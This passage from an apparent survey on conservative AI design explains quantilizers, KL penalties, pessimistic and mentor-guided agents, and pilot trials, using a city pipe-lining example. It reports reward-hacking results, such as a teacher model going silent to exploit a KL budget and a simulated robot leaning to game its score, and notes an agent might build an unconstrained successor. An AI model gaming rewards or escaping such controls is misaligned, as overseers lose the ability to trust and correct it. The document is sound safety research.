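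Three days later, Christiano raised a more basic objection. He felt hopeless about an AI that has to guess how people would extend the word "burrito" to new cases. He preferred to define a burrito as anything a real judge, given enough time, would accept. The AI then earns its reward by making things the judge will accept. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, the AI will learn it because it helps earn that reward, and nobody has to design conservatism separately.

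The hard part is building the judge. Christiano thought it probably needed to be only modestly more capable than the AI making the burritos. The judge might check 1% of them, so it could spend 50 times as much effort on each one it checked as the AI spent making it. Yudkowsky asked about poisons unknown to the judge's builders.

Yudkowsky's question seems decisive for hidden side effects. If the judge can't detect a slow poison, the AI has no reason to avoid it, and 50 times the effort won't help if nobody knows what to test for. The original five burritos don't contain the poison, whether or not the judge could have found it.

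### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor turned the vague idea of staying close to what people do into a precise rule with a guarantee. She was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Her rule, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, starts from a *base distribution*, the range of actions that people might take and the probability of each. An AI that follows the rule, called a *quantilizer*, ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one at random. If 100 engineers each propose a way to protect the city's pipes, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1 picks one of the ten highest-scoring proposals. With $q$ = 1 it imitates the engineers, and as $q$ approaches zero it always picks the best proposal that any of them might make.

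Let $D(a)$ be the probability that people would take action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Keeping only the top fraction $q$ multiplies the probability of each remaining action by $1/q$ and reduces the rest to zero (an action on the borderline falls somewhere between). So for every action,

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the hidden cost of action $a$, which can be zero but not negative. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is

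$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{E_D[c]}{q}$$

The ranking doesn't use the hidden cost $c$, so nobody has to know what it is. The bound covers leaching, cancer and harms that no one has imagined. If people's own choices carry an average hidden cost of \$1,000 and $q$ = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most \$100,000, which it reaches only if all the harm comes from the top-scoring 1% of actions. If harm is unrelated to score, the expected cost stays at \$1,000.

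A maximiser, an AI that always takes the highest-scoring action, has no such limit. Suppose people would take a certain action once in a billion times, and it has a hidden cost of \$100 billion. The action adds only \$100 to the average hidden cost of what people do. But if it also has the highest score, a maximiser takes it every time and incurs the full \$100 billion. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 takes it at most once in ten million times, at an expected cost of at most \$10,000.

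In the earlier example of rare disasters, one design in 10,000 showed an extra \$10 million in savings but left out something that would later cost \$20 million. Suppose the designs in that example are the ones human engineers would propose.

| $q$ | Chance of picking a disastrous design | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | \$1.7 million |
| 1% | 1% | \$2.5 million |
| 0.1% | 10% | \$2.1 million |
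| 0.01% | Nearly 100% | −\$10 million |

A careless choice of $q$ can therefore still be disastrous, but the city can use the bound to choose $q$. If records show that ordinary waterworks projects do \$1,000 of unexpected harm on average, and the city can accept \$50,000, then $q$ should be at least 2%. The city needs to know only how much harm ordinary projects do, which is much easier to find out than the harm from a new polymer.

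According to MIRI, a quantilizer also gets the highest expected score of any rule that never takes an action more than $1/q$ times as often as people do. It does this by taking the top-scoring actions as often as that limit allows.

### What the guarantee needs and what it gives up

How much protection the guarantee gives depends on the base distribution. An average hidden cost of \$1,000 could mean a little harm every time, or a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that costs \$1 billion. In the second case, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 could raise the chance of catastrophe to one in 10,000 and still satisfy the bound, which few people would find reassuring.

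The average also has to include only harms, with no side benefits subtracted. Suppose half of the actions people take each have a side benefit of \$1 million and the other half each do \$1 million of harm. The average is zero, but a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.5 might pick only from the harmful half. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation of people has a guarantee.

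Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple video games with flawed scores. In one, a one-legged simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but scored points for leaning forward. An AI trained only on the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on the higher-scoring human attempts did better than the score-maximisers in all three games. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The winning quantilizer used $q$ = 0.01 on 3,835 human attempts, so it learned from only about 38 examples.

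*Quantilizers and Generative Models* explains that one practical way to build a quantilizer is to train a model on human text, have it write 100 plans and keep the best. This is close to $q$ = 0.01, and a similar bound holds, because no plan can be chosen more than 100 times as often as the model writes it. The wide search described earlier would therefore have the same protection if all its candidates were drawn from what people would propose. An AI that invents polymers by adjusting molecules lacks this protection.

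The post questions whether quantilizers are worth using. Writing 100 plans to get one takes 100 times as much computing, and the improvement may be smaller than a better model would provide. A more selective quantilizer is also more likely to pick something strange, such as a plan the model wrote while imitating a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate people at all, and that the more serious danger is a base distribution that wasn't safe to begin with.

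The same limit applies to good ideas as well as bad ones. AlphaGo estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose Move 37. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 would play it at most 1% of the time, however good it was.

Suppose only one engineer in a million would think of a certain excellent pipe lining. To have an even chance of proposing it, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of 0.000002 or less. But at that setting, \$1,000 of average hidden cost could become \$500 million. The bound applies equally to wonderful and terrible ideas that hardly anyone would have, so the city can't relax it for one without relaxing it for the other. A quantilizer is safe because it doesn't search far beyond what the city's engineers would propose, but the city wanted an AI in the first place because an AI can do that.

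### Penalising distance from people

Developers of language models often use a softer version of the same idea. They train the model to earn a high reward but subtract a penalty for moving away from a base model, which learned to predict human text. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to answer $a$ and $D(a)$ is the base model's probability, it is

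$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,D) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{D(a)}$$

The distance is measured in *nats*. If the base model gives an answer with 1% probability, a model that always gives that answer is 4.6 nats away from the base model. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 is also 4.6 nats away.

But the KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare action becomes much more likely. Suppose people take a catastrophic action once in a million times and an AI takes it once in 100, but otherwise behaves exactly like them. The AI's divergence from people is less than 0.1 nats, far smaller than the quantilizer's. Yet the AI makes the catastrophe 10,000 times as likely, while the quantilizer can make it at most 100 times as likely. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward has heavy tails under the base model, an AI can stay arbitrarily close to that model and earn arbitrarily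 high measured reward while doing no real good. If the errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the KL penalty does lead to good results.

The penalty has worked fairly well for chatbots. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained a chatbot on a weak reward model and graded it with a stronger one. The base model scored 16.4. Training without a penalty reduced the score to 9.2, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.8. A different measure of distance, which penalizes making rare answers common much more heavily, did slightly better at 16.9.

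Some recent work leaves out the penalty, including work on the models GLM-4.5 and Olmo, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty helped a lot with an ordinary reward model but made results worse with one trained to be pessimistic.

### When a model stands in for people

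In practice, these methods use a model to predict what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that using these predictions in place of what people would actually do can make the penalty ineffective.

Suppose a water engineer would never pour solvent into a reservoir. Observing 10,000 of her decisions isn't enough to rule that action out, so a model trained on them might give it a probability of one in 1,000. An AI that matches the model perfectly would pour in solvent one time in 1,000. Its KL divergence from the model would be zero, but its divergence from the engineer would be infinite. Quantilizers have the same weakness. One with $q$ = 0.01 that relies on this model could pour in solvent up to 10% of the time.

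The problem is worst in new situations, where the model has the least data. Two theories could fit everything people have done so far. One is that people will carry on as before. The other is that they will carry on until some particular event happens for the first time, and then do whatever earns the AI's reward. The event hasn't happened yet, so a careful predictor can't rule out the second theory and can only give it less weight for being more complicated. If the second theory takes 20 more bits to describe, it gets about a millionth of the weight of the first.

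An AI could therefore wait for the event and then pursue its reward in any way, and its total distance from the model would be only about 14 nats. Cohen and colleagues prove that some nearly optimal policy always stays this close to the model, provided the event and the reward are simple to describe. More training data hardly helps, because simple events keep happening for the first time. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, have enormous datasets and still encounter road conditions that nobody has recorded.

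The theorem is about an ideal predictor that no computer could run, so the researchers also tried a real one, the language model Mixtral. They trained an AI to play a teacher in a written conversation with Mixtral as the student. The AI earned reward when another program rated the student's replies as positive. Over the whole conversation, the AI could diverge by at most 10 or 20 nats from what Mixtral would have written for the teacher.

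The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half marks. The first few silences used much of the budget, but after that Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so staying silent used almost none of it. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher could also remove blank lines to fit more replies into the conversation.

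If real teachers behaved like this in one conversation in 22,000, copying that behavior would use about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that it is that common, so the AI was probably further from real people than from the model of them. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated Mixtral's own teacher above the 10-nat version 85% of the time and above the 20-nat version 89% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't make silence rarer, and with 20 nats they made it more common.

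The experiment used an old model, Mixtral, and a silent teacher is far from a catastrophe. The result shows that an AI can easily push a model of people into a simple, odd pattern and keep it there, but not that the AI would find a dangerous pattern. For the city, this means a model of its engineers can't be relied on to predict whether they would use a polymer that none of them has ever seen. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic model that requests help when its uncertainty is high, though nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

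In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the approach works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another pointed out that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have tried the steps that led to it. They could recognise the cure, but might still miss the side effects of those unfamiliar steps.

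Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to avoid the trade-off by not tying the AI to a reference. Before their agent learns from a surprising experience, it predicts how it would behave with and without that lesson, and rejects the lesson if the result would be worse by its current values. In seven simulated tasks, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true goal. In three of them, an agent that stopped learning after its early training did much worse, which suggests how much an agent can lose by sticking to what it already does. But the method needs early experience without any cheating in it, and for four of the tasks the researchers got this by removing the opportunity to cheat, which required knowing what the cheat was. The agent also wouldn't reject leaching if nothing had taught it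 that leaching is bad.

### Familiar steps, unfamiliar plans

All these methods depend on how someone describes the options. *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, argues that they will almost never do anything extreme because they choose from many mild actions and very few extreme ones, but how many there are of each depends on how someone counts them. If an AI lists one phosphate plan and 999 slight variations on a polymer, and treats all 1,000 as equally ordinary, a random pick will almost certainly be the polymer. The probabilities have to come from what people would actually do, so that the 999 variations share the small chance that people would choose the polymer.

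The result also depends on how specifically each option is described. Perhaps one engineer in ten would suggest lining the pipes, but only one in a million would suggest this polymer. If the option is "line the pipes", a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 can choose it every time and leave the choice of material to an ordinary search for the best score. If the option is "line the pipes with this polymer", the quantilizer can choose it at most once in 10,000 times. With enough detail, every option becomes unfamiliar, since nobody has ever dosed phosphate in this city's pipes on this exact date.

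A plan can also be strange even when every step is normal. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices. Suppose an AI makes 20 decisions in a row, each time picking from the better-scoring half of what people would do. No single choice is more than twice as likely as it would be for a person, but the whole sequence can be $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely. Applying the rule once to the whole plan restores the twofold limit, but then the AI needs to know how likely people are to carry out whole plans.

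Laidlaw and colleagues found this problem in a simulator of patients with diabetes. The AI gave insulin, and its flawed reward put too much weight on saving money. Keeping each dose close to what an existing policy would give didn't help much, because slightly smaller doses, repeated over time, left patients with dangerous glucose levels. Penalising the AI for reaching unusual combinations of glucose level and dose worked much better.

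| What the penalty kept close to the existing policy | True score (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −599 |
| Each dose | −73 |
| Glucose levels and doses together | −49 |
| Existing policy, with no further training | −73 |

The penalty could depend on glucose because the simulator tracked it, but a similar penalty for the city would require tracking what is in the water eight years from now.

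One commenter on Cohen and colleagues' work suggested checking that behaviour looks normal at every scale, both word by word and in summary. The silent teacher would probably fail the summary check, and the vinyl pipes in New England might have failed it too. Manufacturers already knew how to work with vinyl, dry cleaners had used the solvent for years, and coating a pipe was routine. But summarised in one line, the plan was to run the city's drinking water through pipes coated with dry-cleaning fluid.

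## Pessimism about the unfamiliar, and asking for help

Quantilizers and KL penalties keep an AI close to what people would probably do, so they need a good guess about what people would do in situations nobody has faced. Another approach makes the AI expect the worst wherever it lacks experience, so it avoids unfamiliar actions or hands the decision to a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy that acts in its place.

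### Lava that the designer forgot

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects only dirt and grass, so her scoring rule rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises crossing grass. The robot then comes to some lava, which the rule doesn't penalise. If the robot follows the rule literally, it drives into the lava.

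Their remedy is for the robot to treat the rule as evidence about what Alice wants. Let $\phi$ count the squares of each terrain on a path, and let $w$ be the points that Alice would really want to give for each. After seeing her rule, the robot believes

$$P(w \mid \text{rule}) \propto P(w)\,\frac{e^{k\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average terrain count that her rule produces on the map she had in mind, $k$ is how good the robot assumes she is at writing rules, and $Z(w)$ adjusts for how well other behaviour would have scored on that map. Alice's map has no lava, so the lava count is zero on every path and the weight on lava drops out of the formula. The robot therefore stays exactly as unsure about lava as it was before.

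The robot may still cross the lava even if it is unsure what lava is worth. Suppose it thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points. The short route crosses one such square and otherwise earns 8 points, while the long route earns 6. The lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises expected points takes the short route. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the long route, because the short one could leave it with −2 points.

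Like an impact measure, worst-case planning needs a baseline. If the robot counts its starting position as zero, it tends to stay put when it is very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by counting the typical terrain on Alice's map as zero.

On small test maps that were about 5% lava, the method reliably avoided the lava when the robot had a sensor for each type of terrain. It also did well without a lava sensor, when the robot had only 50 raw readings per square. Every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, since none of those labels fits lava.

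The robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if Alice had forgotten to mention gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the robot ask her about such things, though they didn't build that part.

The robot knows it is about to drive on lava but doesn't know whether Alice minds. With the polymer lining, the uncertainty is about effects rather than preferences. The city certainly doesn't want poison in its water, but it doesn't know whether the lining will release any.

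### Acting on the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case planning to uncertainty about the world. Their agent considers many *world models*, each of which predicts what will happen after any action. It ranks them by how likely they are given its experience, and keeps the most likely ones until together they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then picks the plan whose worst result among those models is best:

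$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\beta} V_\nu^{\pi}$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected reward of plan $\pi$ in world $\nu$. In the city's case, the agent might have three models.

| Possible world | Agent's belief | Value of phosphate | Value of lining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lining sheds nothing harmful | 90% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The lining sheds a slow poison | 8% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| The phosphate ruins the river | 2% | 0.2 | 0.9 |

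An agent that averages over the three rows would choose the lining, which scores 0.84 against 0.69 for the phosphate. A pessimistic agent with $\beta$ = 85% would also choose the lining, because it considers only the first row. With $\beta$ = 95%, it also considers the second row and chooses the phosphate.

The agent can be cautious without thinking of leaching. Its world models include every computer program within some limit on time and memory. For any event $E$ that such a program can detect, one of the models matches the real world until $E$ happens, then gives zero reward forever. Experience can't count against this model until $E$ happens. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, so causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero and the agent does something else. If every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the mentor decides.

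Cohen and Hutter use this to prove that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true model, and $c_E$ is its initial belief in the disaster model divided by $w(\mu)$. If $w(\mu)$ is 1% and $c_E$ is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ = 99.99999%. Letting the mentor act for a long time before the agent takes over would help, because it would raise the agent's belief in the true model.

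The guarantee needs no list of harms, and it holds even for a catastrophe that nobody would recognise at the time. But it covers only events that happen as soon as the agent acts, a limit Cohen discusses in an Alignment Forum post (michaelcohen, 2020). "The agent takes an action that will eventually cause a catastrophe" also counts as such an event, but detecting it may take a much more complex program. A program can easily detect that somebody has installed a polymer lining, but it would have to predict the chemistry to detect that the lining will leach in its eighth year. The city can therefore get a guarantee against all new linings much more easily than one against only the harmful ones.

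The agent also hands control to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of handing over control falls to zero, though they can't say how quickly.

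The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, no matter how high $\beta$ is. Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to use any pattern it is at least 99% sure is real, and they think people miss many such patterns.

Cohen calls the agent "definitely not tractable" and is unsure how useful it would be with $\beta$ high enough for safety. One approximation he suggests is an adversary that takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple world model that fits the past but makes the plan look stupid. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on the post that the criticisms of impact measures apply here too, since a method safe enough to rule out every catastrophe may not be useful enough to replace other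 AI.

### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get similar caution from an agent that simply maximises expected reward. The real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing they could be as low as $-L$, a large negative number. After a long run of good rewards, it becomes confident that familiar actions will keep giving good rewards. It can't be confident about an unprecedented action, which might give slightly higher rewards or a reward of $-L$ for ever.

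Suppose an action leads to $-L$ for ever with probability $p$, and otherwise always earns the maximum of 1. Its expected value is

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) = 1 - p(L+1)$$

If $L$ is 999, a 0.1% chance of disaster lowers the value to 0, and a 1% chance lowers it to −9. A phosphate dose that reliably earns 0.7 is a much better choice. The name refers to an employee who is paid too well to risk leaving. If the agent's usual rewards were near the bottom of the scale, it would have much less to lose by trying something new.

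A mentor takes over for one step whenever the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. With $L$ = 999, this happens if even the best plan has a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster. The lining alone wouldn't trigger this, because the agent could still choose phosphate. But if a chemical that nobody had ever seen turned up in the reservoir, even the usual dose might look risky, and a mentor would decide what to do.

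Mentors also take over at random, so the agent can learn from strategies it would never have tried. In the schedule used for the proofs, the chance of starting a random turn at step $t$ is $t^{-1/3}$, and each turn lasts $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the agent looks. The table gives the share of time these turns would take.

| Step | Agent looks about 10 steps ahead ($\gamma$ = 0.9) | About 100 steps ahead ($\gamma$ = 0.99) |
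|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56% | 93% |
| 1 million | 19% | 70% |
| 1 billion | 3% | 26% |

The share eventually falls to zero, but an agent that looks far ahead would need its mentors most of the time for its first million steps.

### The shortest rule that picks out this moment

Ebtekar and Cohen use *stopping complexity* to define "unprecedented" without relying on anyone's list of features. It is the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts at exactly this moment. "Halt the first time somebody puts a polymer lining in a pipe" is a short rule, so that moment is highly novel. An ordinary day of dosing phosphate usually has no such rule, because any short description of it would also fit an earlier day.

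The definition does pick up some harmless moments. "Halt at step 1,000,000" is short too, so the agent may be wary of round numbers.

The link to caution is the same as in the 2020 paper. For every halting rule, the agent gives some weight to a world that behaves normally until the rule halts and then gives a reward of $-L$ forever. Worlds with shorter rules get more weight, and nothing in the record can rule out a world whose rule has only just halted. Disaster therefore seems more likely to the agent at more novel moments.

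Their safety theorem is that the agent's own policy never acts at a moment whose novelty is above a certain threshold, and that raising $L$ lowers the threshold. It follows that the agent never causes an event $E$ until a mentor has caused it, provided that

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell whether $E$ has happened, and $C$ is a constant. Every extra bit doubles the $L$ required. A 20-bit event needs $L$ to be about a million times $2^C$. A 100-bit event, about as long as twelve typed characters, needs about $10^{30}$ times $2^C$. A program that could recognise slow poisoning would surely be much longer than that.

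If $L$ is larger than the minimum, one precedent isn't enough to let the agent cause the event. If $L$ is a thousand times the minimum, the agent itself can't cause the event until at least the 37th occurrence.

The other theorem guarantees that for all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps, the agent performs about as well as the best mentor, or better. But the limit on its total squared shortfall includes the term $6(L+1)^2\,T^{2/3}$. Since the shortfall at any one step is at most 1, the limit is uninformative until it is less than $T$. With $L$ = 999, that takes more than $10^{20}$ steps. The agent might do much better than this worst-case limit, but protection against complicated events needs an enormous $L$, which makes the performance guarantee useless for any realistic length of time.

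Ebtekar and Cohen list other limits. No computer can run the ideal agent, because that would require considering every possible program. The agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it may never achieve results that require more skill than any mentor has. The mentors have to be safe even when they take over in the middle of something that the agent or another mentor started. The agent might also build a successor without handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Nobody has tested the idea in an experiment yet.

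### Asking when nothing similar has come up before

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) starts from a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent can't tell which is which. It can't learn by trial and error because a wrong choice is permanent. Asking a mentor who knows the right action solves the problem.

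To avoid asking about everything, the agent has to judge which situations are alike. Plaut and colleagues describe each situation as a point in a space with $n$ dimensions, such as water temperature, acidity and chlorine level. They assume that if the agent copies what the mentor did in situation $s'$ when it is really in situation $s$, the extra risk is at most proportional to the distance between them:

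$$\text{extra risk} \le c\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm suggests an action. The agent looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked the mentor and the mentor chose that action. If the distance between that situation and the current one is more than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks the mentor what to do.

They prove that over $T$ steps, both the number of questions and the agent's total shortfall compared with the mentor grow no faster than about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The questions therefore become rarer, but very slowly when $n$ is large. The table shows how often the agent would ask if we ignore the constants in the formula.

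| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, over 1 million steps | Over 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 50 | 87% | 82% |

A water system could easily need ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" for large $n$. They suggest that existing data on the mentor's decisions could reduce the number of questions considerably.

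The agent learns only from the mentor's choices and never sees a reward, which is an advantage when harmful side effects are hidden. Calibrated Collective Oversight becomes less cautious when nobody reports a harm, but this agent doesn't, because it doesn't rely on reports. The mentor also doesn't need to be the best possible decision-maker, since the guarantee is only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor.

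The weak point is the distance, which the agent must measure perfectly even though spotting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which usually carry similar cancer risks. They say that if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a better description would place the two far apart. But somebody would have to know about the jump to write that description. A vinyl lining with solvent left in it looks much like one without, and until 1980 nobody knew that the difference mattered.

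### When the mentor knows no more than the AI

Suppose an AI working for the city asks the city's chief engineer about Option B, the polymer lining. She has never used the polymer and doesn't know what it sheds. All three methods that use a mentor guarantee only that the AI will be about as safe as she is.

She can still help if she has a safe alternative. If she would use phosphate, the AI uses phosphate, and neither of them needs to know any polymer chemistry. Cohen and Hutter similarly note that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous plan even if we could trust that mentor never to stumble into it. It may therefore be safer to ask the engineer "What would you do?" than to show her the lining and ask "Is this all right?" The second question makes her an overseer again, and she would see a good corrosion figure and no sign of leaching.

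She can also help by investigating, for example by asking other cities or soaking a piece of the lining in warm chlorinated water. None of these papers models a mentor who gathers new information before choosing an action.

If she approves the lining, the guarantees don't protect the city. They don't rule out unprecedented events caused by the mentor, and her approval then counts as a precedent. The New England water departments were in her position in 1968. An AI that had learned from them would have had good reason to treat vinyl-lined pipe as normal, and could have kept installing it until 1980.

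### Never finding out that it was harmless

An AI that always avoids the lining never learns whether it was safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies this problem for an agent with no mentor. In each situation, the agent can act or abstain. If it abstains, it always earns a reward of zero and doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. Acting earns at most 1 but can do unlimited harm.

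They prove that if everything the agent meets is far from what it knows, no method can guarantee good results. For example, acting might always earn a reward of 1 in one world and always do enormous harm in another. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart without acting, and in the second world acting even once is a catastrophe. If it never acts, it gets none of the reward available in the first world.

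The agent can do better when some situations are close to familiar ones. Their algorithm divides the situations into small cells. In cells near the familiar ones, the agent acts until it has good evidence that acting there is harmful. In distant cells it always abstains, even though acting in some of them would be fine. Over a long enough period, the average loss per step falls to zero, provided the situations keep coming from the same distribution.

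A city could explore slightly different phosphate doses this way, but the polymer is probably too unlike anything the city has used. The algorithm also assumes that the agent sees the result soon after it acts, so if the polymer started leaching in the eighth year, it would at first look like a success.

An agent with a mentor can learn about the lining only if the mentor tries it. Cohen and Hutter's agent could then learn from the result, and so could the Golden Handcuffs agent, whose random turns give an adventurous mentor more chances to try things. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors if somebody can formally verify that they are safe, but that is hard to do when the danger is an unknown property of a polymer. Plaut and colleagues' agent learns only what the mentor would do, so if the engineer always chooses phosphate, the agent will too, even if the lining is excellent.

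### What researchers have tried in practice

The Golden Handcuffs agent and Cohen and Hutter's agent exist only as mathematics, and Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Researchers have tried simpler ways for an agent to ask for help or stop.

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut) describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. They then let the agent hand the rest of a level to an expert, and compared ways of deciding when it should do so.

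The results were moderate at best. Asking for help when the agent had no strongly preferred action worked fairly well, and so did asking with a fixed chance at every step. Some standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than choosing levels at random, possibly because a coin in a new place is too subtle a change for them to detect. Plaut points out that asking at a fixed rate works only because running to the wall does no harm in this game. An agent that does damage on the way to the wrong goal needs to ask before it starts.

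*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested whether large language model agents are safer when they may abandon a risky task. Twelve models worked through 144 tasks with simulated tools, and another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling the models they could quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. A stricter instruction, which listed situations in which they had to quit, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

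One of those situations was being unable to rule out negative consequences. Hardly anyone can rule those out, so a model that obeyed literally would have quit almost every task. The small loss of helpfulness suggests that the models used their own judgment about which risks were serious. Plaut adds that the experiment can't separate the effect of quitting from the effect of reminding a model to be careful. It also used only one set of tasks.

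It is less clear whether that judgment is reliable. Suppose a mistake costs \$1,000 and a person's time costs \$50. An agent should then ask a person whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%. If the true chance is 10% but the model estimates 2%, it won't ask. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that language models misjudge their own reliability and differ widely in how readily they pass a decision to a person.

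*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) works out when an agent should stop partway through its reasoning and hand over to a stronger model. The agent keeps estimating its chance of completing the task, and hands over when carrying on would cost more on average. This could prevent a lot of wasted work, but it wouldn't help with the lining. The city's AI could be almost certain that the lining will cut corrosion, and be right, so it would have no reason to ask about leaching.

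## Trials, reversibility and the price of refusing

The city can line the pipes under a few streets first, test the water there for a couple of years, and stop if something goes wrong. When a trial like this is possible, uncertainty about the size of a risk is a weaker reason to refuse.

### Why an uncertain risk can deserve a trial

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that when a well-known risk and a poorly known one look equally large, people should prefer the poorly known one, as long as they can change their minds later.

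In their main example, a patient needs treatment in two successive periods. The old treatment works half the time. Nobody knows how often the new one works, and every rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely, so it also has a 50% chance of working the first time. If it works, the patient's estimate of its success rate rises to two-thirds, and the patient stays with it. If it fails, the estimate falls to one-third, and the patient switches to the old treatment. The expected number of healthy periods is

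$$\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac23\right)+\tfrac12\left(0+\tfrac12\right)\approx 1.08$$

A patient who takes the old treatment twice can expect exactly 1 success on average. The difference is *option value*, the value of being able to change course after learning something. If doctors had already tried the new treatment 200 times with 100 successes, one more success would raise the estimate only to 50.2%, and the option value would be close to zero.

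Side effects work the same way. Suppose one drug has a side effect known to harm 1% of users. A second drug also has a 1% risk on average, but its true rate could be 10% (a 5% chance), 5% (another 5%), 1% (about 18%) or 0.1% (about 72%). If the regulator withdraws the second drug whenever the rate turns out to be 5% or 10%, the people who go on taking it face an average risk of 0.28%, while the first drug's risk stays at 1%.

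But someone has to try the new option first. In another of Viscusi and Zeckhauser's examples, an old drug is worth 70 points to each of two patients, and a new one is equally likely to be worth 58 or 80. The first patient to try the new drug can expect 69 points, slightly less than with the old one. The second patient sees the result, picks the better drug and can expect 75. The two do better on average, but only because the first accepts an expected loss, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that medical ethics forbids asking for that. The city has a similar problem, since everyone would share the savings from the lining, while people on the first few streets would take nearly all the early risk.

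### A pilot for the lining

Suppose the lining would save the city \$2 million a year for ten years compared with phosphate. With probability $p$ it does harm instead, which leaves the city with a net loss of \$200 million. The city could first pilot the lining in 5% of its pipes for two years. It would give up 95% of two years' savings, or \$3.8 million, and the pilot would have a 70% chance of revealing any harm. The table shows the result in millions of dollars, assuming that a harm caught in the pilot does 5% of the full damage.

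| | Line everything now | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| Lining is harmless | +20 | +16.2 |
| Lining is harmful and the pilot reveals it | −200 | −10 |
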